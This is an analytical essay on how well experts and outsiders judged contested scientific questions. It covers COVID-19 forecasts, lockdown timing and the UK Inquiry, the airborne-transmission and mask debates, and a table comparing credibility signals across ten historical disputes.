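In a British survey reported in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast* (2021), Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 experts and 2,086 members of the public four questions. Nearly all of them responded between April 7 and 12, 2020. The experts were volunteers recruited through social media. Most were statisticians or mathematical modellers, and only 19 were epidemiologists. Everyone also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. The table shows the median answers about Britain for 2020.

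| | Experts | Most numerate quarter of the public | Whole public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| Infections | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 | about 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections | 9.5 | 30 | 40 | 11.8 |
| Share whose range contained the number of deaths | 36% | 16% | 10% | |

On deaths alone, the experts look only slightly better than numerate laypeople. The other rows show that the closeness was partly luck. The public thought the virus was three or four times deadlier than it was and had infected very few people, and the two mistakes largely cancelled out. The experts had the death rate nearly right and underestimated the spread. That is a more useful kind of error, because anyone who revised the number of infections upwards would have arrived at a good forecast of deaths. (The outcome for infections is itself an estimate,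 which the researchers obtained by dividing the deaths by the death rate.)

The experts were still badly overconfident. If a well-calibrated group gives 75% ranges on many separate questions, the ranges should contain the answer about three times in four. These experts' ranges did so between 36 and 57% of the time on the four questions. Later studies in Germany, Poland and Britain also showed limits to human judgement. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* notes that people in these studies predicted COVID-19 cases over the following weeks better than a combination of models did, but were worse at predicting deaths.

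### Forecasters and markets

Superforecasters are people whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified as unusually accurate at predicting world events. On February 20, they gave a 3% chance that the WHO would report more than 200,000 cases within a month, and two weeks later they had seen no reason to change that estimate, according to the Winton Centre's *It's the ignorance, stupid*. By March 13, they had raised it only to 13% and gave an 86% chance of a total between 100,000 and 200,000, according to Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020). The count passed 200,000 by March 19, according to Good Judgment Open's *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020).

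The February figure is easier to defend than the March one. In February nearly all known cases were in China, where growth was slowing. By March 12 the total was 125,288 and had risen by about 7,000 in a day, after 5,000 the day before. To pass 200,000 by March 20, the daily rise had to average about 9,300, only a third more than the latest rise. Eurasia Group's commentary assumed the daily rise would hold steady, which gave 190,000, but noted that the pace could easily increase. Because cases outside China were doubling every few days, the commentary should have treated a steady daily rise as the optimistic case.

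According to Penn Today, Tetlock later said that experts had been very good at warning of the basic danger but perhaps less skilled at adapting to events. The superforecasters were also slow to adapt on this question.

Users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, did somewhat better at showing their uncertainty. Metaculus' *How many infections of COVID-19 will be estimated to have occurred* (2020) closed in late March with a median forecast of 331 million infections worldwide by the end of the year. The answer was more than a billion, which users had given a 29% chance. *How many people will die* (Jgalt, 2020) had a community forecast of 2.04 million deaths, against an eventual estimate of 5.08 million, even though it stayed open until November. Investors, who had money at stake, also missed the danger. American shares reached a record high on February 12 and did not fall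 steeply until later.

Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* argued that almost nobody could have predicted the pandemic in mid-February, and that the real failure was how people acted on the odds they had. It argued that a 10% chance of catastrophe was reason enough to prepare, but journalists and officials treated "probably won't happen" as "no need to worry". It praised the journalist Kelsey Piper, who wrote on February 6 that a nightmare pandemic was unlikely but possible and told readers to stock up on essentials.

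The argument is persuasive for cheap precautions such as buying test kits, but less so for expensive ones, as the swine flu programme showed. The blog admired the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci for warning about the coronavirus in February 2020, but she had given much the same warning about Ebola in 2014, when official projections reached a million cases and about 30,000 occurred. Preparing both times made sense only if it cost little compared with the harm it might prevent. The argument is also too lenient on forecasters. Imperial had published a reproduction number of 2.6 in January, and a virus that spreads at that rate will keep crossing borders unless people act to stop it.

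### What a week was worth

Delay does so much harm in an epidemic because infections grow exponentially. If cases double every three days, they grow about fivefold in a week (2^(7/3) ≈ 5). A government that acts a week later starts with about five times as many infections, and one that acts two weeks later starts with about 25 times as many.

Hospital cases appear too late to serve as a warning. Lipsitch pointed out that patients need intensive care about three weeks after infection. At the same rate of growth, infections double seven times in three weeks, so by the time the first ten patients reach intensive care, infections have multiplied 128-fold since those patients were infected.

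Evidence from two Chinese cities was available before the worst of the Western outbreaks. Officials in Guangzhou imposed controls early in the city's outbreak, while officials in Wuhan imposed them late. Guangzhou's peak need for intensive care beds was a hundredth of Wuhan's, Lipsitch told the Harvard Gazette (2020). About 20 days of growth at a three-day doubling time would produce a hundredfold difference.

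Taiwan acted even earlier. On December 31, 2019, its officials began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers for symptoms. It later quarantined people arriving from abroad and traced each patient's contacts, and it never needed a national lockdown. Taiwan recorded seven deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 among nearly 24 million people, a rate that would have meant about 20 deaths in Britain.

Britain could not simply have copied Taiwan's response. Taiwan had suffered badly from SARS and had built the staff, laws and habits for dealing with the next such virus, while many infected travellers reached Britain from Italy and Spain before anyone was looking for them. But Taiwan's officials showed that the virus could be contained in a crowded, well-connected place, and they acted before they knew how deadly it was. They did not need to settle the argument between Ioannidis and Lipsitch, because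 with few cases, contact tracing took so little effort that it was worth doing at any plausible death rate.

The British government introduced advisory measures on March 16, including isolation for people with symptoms and quarantine for their households, and ordered a lockdown on March 23. Its scientists were also short of information. In a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Ferguson said that the government's modelling group got approval only on March 16 to use data he had requested. The Inquiry also asked him about a complaint from the editor of *The Lancet* that the government's scientific advisers had paid too little attention to early papers by Chinese scientists.

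### The Inquiry's verdict

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, published its findings on political decisions in November 2025. Hallett called the response "too little, too late" and February 2020 "a lost month", as quoted in RTHK's *UK Covid inquiry says lockdown delay cost 23,000 lives* (2025). According to the inquiry's *Module 2 report*, ministers had no real choice but to lock down by March 23, though "it was through their own acts and omissions that they had no choice". The inquiry also found that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary, as quoted in The Week's *UK’s COVID lockdown delay led to 23 000 excess deaths inquiry concludes* (2025).

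Ferguson's team at Imperial made headlines with its finding that locking down a week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. The team had an obvious interest in showing that earlier action would have worked.

If infections had been doubling every three days, locking down a week earlier should have meant starting with a fifth of the infections, and so roughly 80% fewer deaths. The estimated reduction of 48% implies that infections not quite doubled in the week before lockdown, which makes sense if many people were already following the advice of March 16. The estimate therefore depends on how fast the virus was still spreading in that week, when Britain was testing very few people. If voluntary changes had almost stopped the growth, locking down a week earlier would have saved far fewer lives than estimated.

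Critics attacked both the figure and the Inquiry's reasoning. UnHerd (2025) complained that the Inquiry had ignored peer-reviewed studies of whether lockdowns reduced deaths. The Inquiry should have considered those studies, although they are hard to interpret because governments tended to lock down where the epidemic was already bad. Heneghan and Jefferson (2025), in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, objected that the Inquiry blamed governments for following scientific advice that proved wrong, for instance about spread without symptoms, without asking why the advisers had accepted it. They later accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact, according to Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*.

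Britain's statistics regulator agreed with part of that last complaint. The Inquiry's summary had stated that modelling "has established" the 48% reduction. Writing for the regulator, Humpherson (2026) questioned that wording in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, because a model can only estimate the effect of something that never happened. The Inquiry's secretary accepted that the word was "too definitive", and noted that the regulator was not disputing its conclusions about the timing of lockdowns (Connah, 2026). The correction does not undermine the case that Britain acted too late, which rests on the speed of growth and on the weeks lost in February, when testing and tracing might still have been enough. Nobody can say with much confidence whether the final week of delay caused 10,000 deaths or 40,000.

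## Whether COVID-19 was airborne, and whether masks worked, 2020 to 2024

Most precautions short of a lockdown depended on how the coronavirus spread. If sick people mainly sprayed it onto others in drops that fell within a metre or two, it made sense to keep a distance, wash hands and wipe surfaces. If people mainly breathed it in from the air of a shared room, opening windows and meeting outdoors mattered more. In 2020 many specialists in hospital infection control held the first view, and many specialists in the physics of airborne particles held the second. The argument about masks overlapped with this one but involved different evidence.

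### How long a droplet stays in the air

Infection-control guidance called particles wider than about 5 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre) "droplets" and assumed that they soon fell to the ground. It called smaller particles "aerosols", and "airborne" transmission meant breathing those in.

Anyone with some school physics can check the boundary. In still air a small particle quickly reaches a steady speed, at which drag balances its weight:

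v = ρgd² / 18μ

Here ρ is the density of water (1,000 kg/m³), g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²), d is the particle's diameter and μ is the viscosity of air (about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ Pa·s). Dividing 1.5 metres, roughly the height of an adult's mouth, by v gives the time the particle takes to fall.

| Diameter | Falling speed | Time to fall 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 5 µm | 0.08 cm/s | 33 minutes |
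| 10 µm | 0.3 cm/s | 8 minutes |
| 30 µm | 2.7 cm/s | 55 seconds |
| 100 µm | 30 cm/s | 5 seconds |

A particle's falling speed depends on the square of its diameter, so a particle 20 times wider falls 400 times as fast. Air in a room also moves at a few centimetres per second, fast enough to carry most particles smaller than about 30 µm. A 5 µm particle can therefore cross a room many times before it lands. The physical boundary between particles that drop nearby and those that drift is closer to 100 µm.

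The calculation does not show that anyone catches COVID-19 this way, because a drifting particle may contain no live virus, or too little to infect. A 100 µm drop holds 8,000 times as much liquid as a 5 µm one, so it was reasonable to suspect that large drops caused most infections.

### The WHO's position in March 2020

At a press conference on February 11, 2020, the head of the WHO said the new virus was airborne, then apologised for using "the military word" and said he had meant spread by droplets. *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* explains the remark by noting that officials planning for biological weapons treat an unknown respiratory germ as airborne until firm evidence shows otherwise. On March 28 the WHO posted on social media, "FACT: COVID-19 is NOT airborne", and called the opposite claim misinformation.

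The reasons the WHO gave the next day were more careful. *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020) cited an analysis of 75,465 Chinese cases that had reported no airborne transmission. Some hospitals had found none of the virus's genetic material in the air around patients. A laboratory had kept the virus alive in an aerosol for three hours, but it had produced the aerosol with a powerful machine, which did not resemble a cough. The WHO accepted that certain procedures, such as putting a tube into a patient's windpipe, could make the virus airborne, and it called for more air sampling in ordinary patient rooms.

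These were reasons to doubt airborne spread, but they did not justify the word "fact". The Chinese analysis was weaker evidence than its size suggests, because contact tracers mostly find people who were close to a patient. Exhaled particles are also most concentrated near the patient, so both theories predict that most infections will happen there.

The sceptics of airborne spread had two better arguments. In *JAMA* in July 2020, Michael Klompas and colleagues at Harvard pointed out that a person with measles, which is airborne, can infect as many as 18 others, whereas a person with COVID-19 infected about 2.5, much like flu. They added that few health workers who wore ordinary surgical masks around patients had caught the disease. Experience with earlier diseases also supported the sceptics, since hospitals had long relied on distance, masks and handwashing against respiratory infections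 they believed were spread by droplets.

The reproduction number turned out to be a poor guide to how the virus spread. It depends on the route of transmission, but also on how much virus patients breathe out, how much it takes to infect someone and how long patients stay infectious. Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* that tuberculosis spreads only through the air and is less contagious than COVID-19. The reproduction number is also an average, so a value of 2.5 can describe a disease in which most patients infect nobody and a few infect dozens.

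### The Skagit choir and the July letter

On March 10, 2020, 61 members of a choir in Skagit County, Washington, practised together for two and a half hours. One had had cold symptoms for three days and later tested positive. Hamner, Dubbel and colleagues (2020) reported in *High SARS-CoV-2 Attack Rate Following Exposure at a Choir Practice* that 52 of the other 60 fell ill, 32 of whom tested positive, and that two people died.

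Drops alone could explain these infections only if one person had sprayed them into the eyes, noses or mouths of dozens of others, or left the virus on things they touched. But the group had split between two rooms for 50 minutes, many members said they had not eaten the snacks, and nobody reported physical contact. Shared air could have reached everyone. If infectious doses reach singers at random, the share who escape infection is e^(−q), where q is the average number of doses each person inhales. Eight of the 60 escaped, or 13%, which gives an average of about two doses per person.

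Hamner and colleagues, who investigated for the county, did not conclude that the outbreak was purely airborne. The chairs were 15 to 25 cm apart, and members had crowded around the racks to put them away. Ten people fell ill so soon after the practice that they might have caught the virus a week earlier and been infectious that evening. *Model Calculations of Aerosol Transmission and Infection Risk of COVID-19* reproduced an infection rate above 80% from aerosols, but only by assuming an unusually infectious singer, so the model shows only that aerosols could have caused the outbreak. The choir also became famous because its outbreak was extreme. Two days after its practice, a conductor in Berlin led a rehearsal of 42 singers on the day he noticed his first symptoms, and ten caught the virus, according to *Analysis of two choir outbreaks acting in concert*.

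On July 6, 2020, Lidia Morawska, an aerosol physicist in Brisbane, and Donald Milton, a physician at the University of Maryland, published an appeal to health authorities titled *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)*. A total of 239 scientists from 32 countries signed it. Morawska and Milton (2020) argued that people exhale virus in particles small enough to drift beyond two metres, that this virus survives in such particles, and that studies of the related SARS virus had already suggested airborne spread. They also cited an outbreak among three families in a restaurant in Guangzhou, where video showed no contact between the tables that could explain the infections. They asked for better ventilation, air filters and less crowding, in addition to the existing measures.

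The WHO found the evidence unconvincing, according to *Communicating scientific uncertainty in a rapidly evolving situation*. Infection-control doctors in Canada were sharper. In *Re: It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of COVID-19*, Chagla, Hota and colleagues (2021) accused the two scientists of frightening the public and of drawing premature conclusions without reconciling them with what was happening in hospitals. Their demand for a reconciliation was reasonable, but hospitals are better ventilated than most restaurants and church halls, so a low infection rate among hospital staff was weak evidence about the places where most people were catching the virus.

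### Where 5 micrometres came from

The size boundary that classed some floating particles as falling droplets was a decades-old mistake. In *How did we get here*, Randall, Ewing and colleagues (2021) traced its origin through the citations in official guidance. Many documents gave no source. Others led back to William Wells, an engineer who studied tuberculosis in the 1930s, but Wells had put the boundary at 100 µm. He calculated that drops above that size reach the ground before they dry, while smaller ones dry first and leave specks that can float.

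The 5 µm figure came from research on the lungs. Larger particles mostly lodge in the nose and upper airways, while smaller ones can reach the deepest parts of the lungs, where tuberculosis takes hold. In the early 1960s, an experiment with guinea pigs in a hospital's tuberculosis wing proved that the disease was airborne. Randall and colleagues think later writers then confused the size that reaches the deep lung with the size that stays in the air, although they found no document that explicitly makes the connection. COVID-19 can start in the nose and throat, so where particles land in the body did not justify a 5 µm limit for this disease either.

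The rule that droplets land within one or two metres was no better founded. In German experiments in the 1890s, volunteers rinsed their mouths with a bacterial suspension, and colonies grew on plates up to 9 metres from people who sneezed. Later a speaker gargled with bacteria and recited Shakespeare in an empty House of Commons, and colonies grew more than 21 metres away. But Charles Chapin, an influential American health official, taught from 1910 that respiratory diseases spread by close contact. Doctors had only recently abandoned the theory that foul air causes disease, and Chapin feared that talk of infected air would distract people from hygiene.

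Some of the scientists who wrote this history, including Linsey Marr and Jose Jimenez, had been arguing for airborne transmission since 2020, so they were not neutral. Their account of the 5 µm figure is still convincing, because anyone can check it against Wells's papers or repeat the calculation above.

### Two standards of proof

Most of the WHO's advisers on infection control were hospital clinicians trained in evidence-based medicine, according to *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health*. Evidence-based medicine treats randomised trials as the strongest evidence and reasoning from mechanisms as among the weakest, because many treatments that should have worked in theory have failed in trials. Engineers who protect workers from dust or fumes, by contrast, try to remove a harmful substance once they can show that it reaches people's lungs, without waiting for a trial.

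Each standard suits the decisions its users normally make. Doctors are right to demand strong evidence before adopting a drug, because a useless one exposes patients to side effects without benefit, whereas an engineer who ventilates a room unnecessarily wastes some heat. In 2020 the WHO was applying the doctors' standard to a question that was more like the ones engineers face, at least when the precaution was opening a window.

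The WHO also applied this standard to the airborne theory but not to the droplet theory. Jimenez and colleagues report that a review it commissioned on airborne spread considered only whether researchers had recovered live virus from the air, which nobody had managed for tuberculosis, measles or chickenpox. A literature review published as the pandemic began had found no direct evidence that large droplets were the route of transmission for any disease.

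If the virus was airborne, hospitals needed respirators, tight-fitting masks that filter out fine particles, and in March 2020 there were not enough of them. The shortage gave officials a reason to prefer the droplet theory and may have influenced them. Outsiders could see this motive, but it did not show that officials were wrong. A frank statement that supplies had to go to the riskiest wards first would have been easier to withdraw later than a claim about how the virus spread.

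### How the official view changed

The WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) revised their positions in small steps, mostly without announcing them. Randall and colleagues report the CDC dates for March and October 2020, and all other dates come from Jimenez and colleagues.

| Date | WHO | CDC |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Not airborne, except during certain medical procedures | Spreads mainly through respiratory droplets |
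| July 2020 | Airborne spread possible but unlikely | |
| September 2020 | | Accepts airborne spread on its website, then removes the text three days later |
| October 2020 | | Begins to use the word "airborne" |
| November 2020 | Promotes ventilation, without explaining the change | |
| April 30, 2021 | Accepts that aerosols are important | |
| May 7, 2021 | | Accepts that inhaling aerosols is important |
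| December 2021 | States on one web page that the virus is airborne at short and long range | |

By 2021 there was evidence that the droplet theory could not easily explain, such as infections between guests in quarantine hotels who had never shared a room. *Airborne transmission of respiratory viruses* (Wang et al., *Science*, 2021) suggested that airborne transmission may be the dominant route for COVID-19. Few scientists now doubt that the route is important, but "may be" is fair because nobody has a reliable figure for each route's share. At conversational distance, it is very hard to tell a virus someone inhaled from one that landed on them.

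In April 2024 the WHO and other health agencies published new terms in the WHO's *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology for pathogens* (2024). The agencies replaced "droplets" and "aerosols" with "infectious respiratory particles", which can be any size, and dropped the 5 µm boundary between them.

In March 2026, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* called Britain's early hospital guidance flawed because it assumed contact transmission and did not properly consider airborne transmission. The Inquiry wants future guidance to treat every plausible route as possible until there is enough evidence to rule it out. This is similar to the military rule that the WHO's head had apologised for invoking. The Inquiry also recommended that the body that writes the guidance include experts in how viruses travel alongside clinicians. According to Randall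 and colleagues, the WHO's infection-control committee had several specialists in handwashing and none in airborne transmission.

### What an outsider could have seen in April 2020

Most of the usual signals of credibility favoured the WHO. It had the authority, and the doctors who agreed with it were treating patients, whereas many of the dissenters were engineers and chemists who had never run a ward. An outsider who judged by how well each discipline fit the question would have had to separate the physics of how far a particle drifts, in which the aerosol scientists were the specialists, from the medical question of whether it makes someone ill.

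There were still good reasons to doubt the social media post of March 28, which had called the matter a fact. In its brief the next day, the WHO stated that the CDC and its European counterpart recommended airborne precautions for all care of COVID-19 patients, so the official bodies disagreed. The WHO also called for further studies on a point that the post had declared settled. Newspapers had reported the Skagit outbreak by the end of March. Barry Jones, a doctor who campaigned on the issue, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that a group of modellers had advised the British government's scientific committee on April 14 that airborne spread was likely and that the size boundary was 100 µm. *Airborne Transmission Route of COVID-19* (Setti, Passarini and colleagues, 2020), published in a journal by April 23, discussed why two metres might not be enough.

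The most useful evidence was the time a 5 µm particle takes to fall to the floor, because an outsider could check it without trusting anyone in the dispute. A journalist who asked a physics teacher would have learned that the official definition was wrong by a wide margin. In April 2020 this would not have proved that COVID-19 was airborne, or that air was the main route, but it would have shown that the aerosol scientists' view was plausible and that the WHO had no basis for excluding it. That was enough to justify opening windows and moving gatherings outdoors, which were easy to do and harmless if the droplet theory was correct.

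### Mask advice and the trials

Airborne spread strengthened the case for respirators but did not settle whether the public should wear masks, because loose surgical and cloth masks let air leak around the edges. Filtration tests also do not measure whether people will wear a mask properly, or at the times when they are most at risk.

Official advice on masks changed faster than official advice on airborne spread. In late February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told Americans to stop buying masks, saying that masks did not protect the public and that health workers needed them. On April 3 the CDC recommended cloth face coverings, mainly because people without symptoms could spread the virus. The WHO still saw no good evidence that week for healthy people wearing masks, but on June 5 it advised governments to encourage mask-wearing where people could not keep their distance.

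Henning Bundgaard and colleagues ran the first large mask trial of the pandemic in Denmark in April and May 2020, when few people there wore masks. They randomly assigned about 6,000 adults to two groups. They advised people in one group to wear surgical masks outside the home and gave them 50 each, and they gave the other group no such advice. Among the 4,862 people who completed their month in the trial, 42 in the mask group (1.8%) caught the virus, compared with 53 in the other group (2.1%). The result was compatible with anything from a 46% reduction in infections to a 23% increase.

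The trial was large enough to detect a halving of the risk, as designed, but not a modest benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction from a risk of 2.1%, a trial needs about 16,500 people in each group, nearly seven times as many in total as completed this one. Only 46% of the mask group reported wearing masks exactly as advised. The trial also could not test whether masks protect other people, because almost none of the people the participants met were taking part.

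A much larger trial in Bangladesh addressed that last problem by randomising whole villages. Between November 2020 and April 2021, Jason Abaluck and colleagues promoted masks in 300 villages and compared them with 300 others, covering about 342,000 adults. They handed out free masks, enlisted local leaders and reminded people in public places. Proper mask-wearing rose from 13% to 42%. In the comparison villages, 0.76% of adults had both COVID-like symptoms and antibodies in their blood, compared with 0.68% in the mask villages. This was an adjusted reduction of about 9%, with a margin of error from zero to 18%. Surgical masks seemed to work better than cloth ones, which showed no clear effect.

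The trial found a 9% reduction when 29 more people in every hundred wore masks. If the benefit is proportional to the number of people wearing them, the reduction would be about 30% if everyone did. That is a guess, and scaling the trial's margin of error in the same way gives a range from zero to about 60%. The trial also had weaknesses, since only about 40% of people with symptoms agreed to a blood test and people in the mask villages also kept further apart. Maria Chikina, Wesley Pegden and Benjamin Recht pointed out in a reanalysis that the two groups had nearly the same number of confirmed cases, 1,086 and 1,106. The rate was lower in the mask villages because staff, who knew which villages were receiving masks, had enrolled more people there.

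### The Cochrane review

In January 2023 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, updated its review of physical measures against respiratory viruses. The lead author was Tom Jefferson, who later criticised the UK Inquiry with Carl Heneghan. The reviewers pooled trials that compared surgical masks with no masks, and estimated that masks multiplied the risk of a flu-like or COVID-like illness by 0.95 (range 0.84 to 1.09). For laboratory-confirmed infections, the figure was 1.01 (range 0.72 to 1.42).

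Jefferson told an interviewer that there was no evidence masks made any difference, and newspaper columnists reported that masks did not work. In March Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, called that reading of the review inaccurate and misleading, and said the results were inconclusive. She was right that they were inconclusive, because a range from 0.72 to 1.42 includes both a 28% reduction in infections, which would be valuable in a pandemic, and a 42% increase.

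Critics, including the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, objected that most of the trials predated COVID-19 and studied flu, often in seasons when little was circulating, and that many participants given masks seldom wore them. Pooling such trials measures the effect of advising people to wear masks, which is what a minister considering a campaign needs to know, but it is less useful to someone deciding whether to wear one on a crowded train. Jefferson's defenders could fairly reply that governments had imposed mask rules on hundreds of millions of people, including young children, with little trial evidence that the rules would work, and had seldom used the rules to gather such evidence.

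A Norwegian trial published in 2024 gave some support to the view that masks worked. Among about 4,600 adults in early 2023, 8.9% of those asked to wear surgical masks in public for two weeks reported a respiratory infection, compared with 12.2% of the others. But participants knew which group they were in and reported their own symptoms, and the trial found no clear effect on COVID-19 itself.

Researchers still disagree about whether respirators protect staff better than surgical masks in hospitals, where the physics suggests the benefit should be largest. Mark Loeb and colleagues randomised about 1,000 health workers in four countries and found COVID-19 in 10.5% of those given surgical masks and 9.3% of those given respirators. The estimated risk with surgical masks ranged from 23% lower than with respirators to 69% higher, and some of the workers probably caught the virus at home. The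 UK Inquiry asked for more research. Experts quoted in BOHS's *COVID-19 Inquiry Report Leaves UK Unprepared for Future Airborne Threats, Experts Warn* replied that the evidence was already clear, and that waiting for more would deny health workers protection they are legally entitled to.

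## Which signs pointed to the experts who were right

The argument about masks is still going on, so we can't tell from it which side an outsider should have believed. Ten other disputes ended clearly enough to judge which side was right. These include the forecasts for Kuwait's burning oil wells, which measurements from aircraft tested within months, but not nuclear winter as a whole.

In the table, R means that an outsider who relied on the signal at the time would have leaned towards the view that events later confirmed. W means they would have leaned the other way, and a dash means the signal didn't favour either view. The first five columns are the signals on Goldman's list. "Field" is how well an expert's discipline fitted the question, and "Prediction" covers forecasts that could be checked by a measurement capable of showing which side was right.

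| Dispute, and the view events bore out | Arguments | Agreement | Credentials | Interests | Record | Field | Mechanism | Prediction | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu: no pandemic | R | W | W | – | – | – | – | R | R |
| La Soufrière: no magma | – | W | – | – | – | – | – | W, then R | – |
| Three Mile Island: no free oxygen | – | W | W | – | – | – | R | – | – |
| CFCs to 1984: a real threat | – | R | – | R | W | – | R | – | – |
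| Ozone hole: chlorine | – | – | – | – | – | – | R | R | R |
| Kuwait smoke: local effects only | – | – | – | – | R | – | W | R | – |
| Millennium bug: no general breakdown | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | R | – |
| BSE: people could catch it | R | W | W | R | – | R | R | R | R |
| COVID-19 toll, spring 2020: very high | R | R | – | – | W | – | R | W, then R | – |
| COVID-19, April 2020: airborne | – | W | W | R | – | – | R | – | – |
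| **Right / wrong** | 3 / 0 | 2 / 5 | 0 / 4 | 3 / 0 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 0 | 6 / 1 | 5 / 0, 2 mixed | 3 / 0 |

Of the table's 90 entries, 52 are dashes. Hindsight bias probably makes the useful clues look more obvious than they were, and another scorer would change some of the entries. The BSE row is the fullest partly because a public inquiry later examined the evidence, which made the clues easier to find.

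### Mechanisms and measurements

A checkable mechanism has the second-best record, behind predictions, and was often available sooner. Nearly every side in these disputes had some kind of mechanism, but the useful sign was a step that an outsider could check without trusting either side, such as how long a 5 µm particle takes to fall or whether anyone had shown that BSE came from scrapie.

Kuwait is the exception. Sunlight can lift dark smoke, as Sagan said, but the smoke from the wells started too low. The warning about saccharin, one of the four cases that Hansen and Tickner accepted as false alarms, was wrong for a similar reason. Saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists now generally agree that it does not in people. Hansen and Tickner think that nobody could have known this when American regulators required a warning label in 1977. In both cases, a step in the argument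 was true under some conditions but not under those in dispute. By contrast, scientists had tested most of the steps in the CFC theory in the atmosphere. An outsider should therefore ask whether anyone has seen a step happen under the conditions in dispute, as well as whether it can happen.

Checking predictions against measurements never favored only the experts who turned out to be wrong, but the first result was misleading in two cases. Better measurements later corrected the report of fresh glass at La Soufrière and the antibody survey in Santa Clara County. A government that relies on measurements therefore also has to pay for a second measurement soon after the first.

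The swine flu case shows how little a small test can establish about how deadly a virus is. Hansen and Tickner describe a British experiment in which researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed minor symptoms. The researchers concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely and mass vaccination unnecessary. Tests on monkeys also suggested a mild disease. But if a virus killed one patient in fifty, all six volunteers would survive about 89% of the time (0.98⁶), so the experiment provided almost no evidence about whether swine flu could kill on the scale of 1918. The absence of swine flu during the Southern Hemisphere's winter was much better evidence that a pandemic was unlikely.

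Three disputes offered no useful measurement in time: the hydrogen bubble, CFCs before 1985 and airborne spread in April 2020.

### Headcount, credentials and confidence

The side with more experts was wrong in five of the seven disputes where the count gave any guidance. In several of those five, the experts' agreement was less independent than it looked. President Ford's advisers voted unanimously for the swine flu programme, but according to Hansen and Tickner, many of them felt that Ford had already decided and the discussion was a formality. The laboratories that supported Mattson had all started from Hendrie's worry, and British ministers kept repeating the conclusion of one committee.

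The number of experts who held a view was a better guide to who was right when those experts had worked separately. The American modellers who forecast COVID-19 deaths well in March 2020 had each submitted their own probabilities. Successive panels with different members took the CFC theory seriously, even as their estimates changed. A show of hands in a meeting is weaker evidence than the same number of estimates that people wrote down before they talked. This pattern fits Goldman's mathematics, although two successes are not much support for it.

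Credentials never pointed to the experts who were right in these ten disputes. Both sides had qualified people, and the more eminent side was often the one defending an official position. Mazur found that valid warnings came more often from research at recognised institutions, but that finding came from comparing scientists with campaigners and government agents. Credentials can help an outsider decide whom to listen to, but they are much less useful for choosing between two professors. Mazur also found, according to Resources, that a warning was more likely to be true if it came on its own than when the news was already full of other health threats.

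Confidence, which is not one of the nine signals, was also a poor guide to who was right. The prefect of Guadeloupe, Britain's chief medical officer and the WHO all sounded certain and were wrong. Stello, who was right about the hydrogen bubble, admitted that he could not yet prove it. The counterexample is Tazieff, who was as sure of himself as anyone in these disputes and was right that no magma would come.

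### Signals that were seldom wrong and seldom available

Interests, unanswered arguments and willingness to revise each pointed to the right experts in three of the ten disputes and gave no guidance in the other seven.

Knowing an expert's interests helped an outsider judge the expert's advice more than the data. DuPont's ozone figures were sound, but its advice to wait suited its business. A journalist with no scientific training could have noticed that some arguments had gone unanswered, including Alexander's question about when to stop preparing for mass vaccination and Davies's about cattle that were infected but looked healthy.

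Willingness to revise was not a reliable sign of who was right. The CFC manufacturers announced in advance what evidence would change their minds, which is supposed to be a good sign, but that evidence would have come too late. Tazieff hardly changed his position and was right about the outcome.

Several signals also favoured Richard Lacey on whether people could catch BSE, but not on how many would die. The signals apply to particular claims, so an expert who should be believed on one claim should not automatically be believed on another.

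Expertise in the relevant field was a useful sign of who was right only in the case of BSE, where the Southwood committee had no specialist in prion diseases. In the other cases, both sides could usually reasonably claim relevant expertise, or each was expert in half of the subject.

Track record favoured the experts who were right in only one of the three disputes, although Goldman thought it might be the novice's best evidence. The CFC forecasts changed so much that sound chemistry looked unreliable, and Ioannidis's reputation for catching bad research lent credibility to a death rate that was too low. The record helped in the Kuwait dispute because Sagan's group had already had to lower its estimate of nuclear winter. In all three disputes, outsiders could go by the experts' reputations, but nobody had systematically recorded how often their predictions were right. Two long research programmes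 have kept such records for other kinds of question.

### Tetlock's political forecasters

For about 20 years, Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 experts in politics, universities, business and journalism and checked them against what happened. Long Now Foundation (2007) lists 28,000 forecasts, while WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* lists more than 82,000. Most of the questions had three possible answers, so the larger figure probably counts each answer's probability separately.

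Lehrer, who interviewed Tetlock, reports that the experts chose the right answer less than 33% of the time on average, slightly worse than random guessing. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said his main finding was that the experts were seriously overconfident.

Most of the signs an outsider might use to pick a good forecaster made no difference. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that experts with long experience did no better than others, and neither did experts forecasting in their own field. Knowing a subject raised their confidence more than their accuracy. According to Swedroe's *Foxes More Right Than Hedgehogs*, access to classified information did not help either, and the most famous forecasters were the worst.

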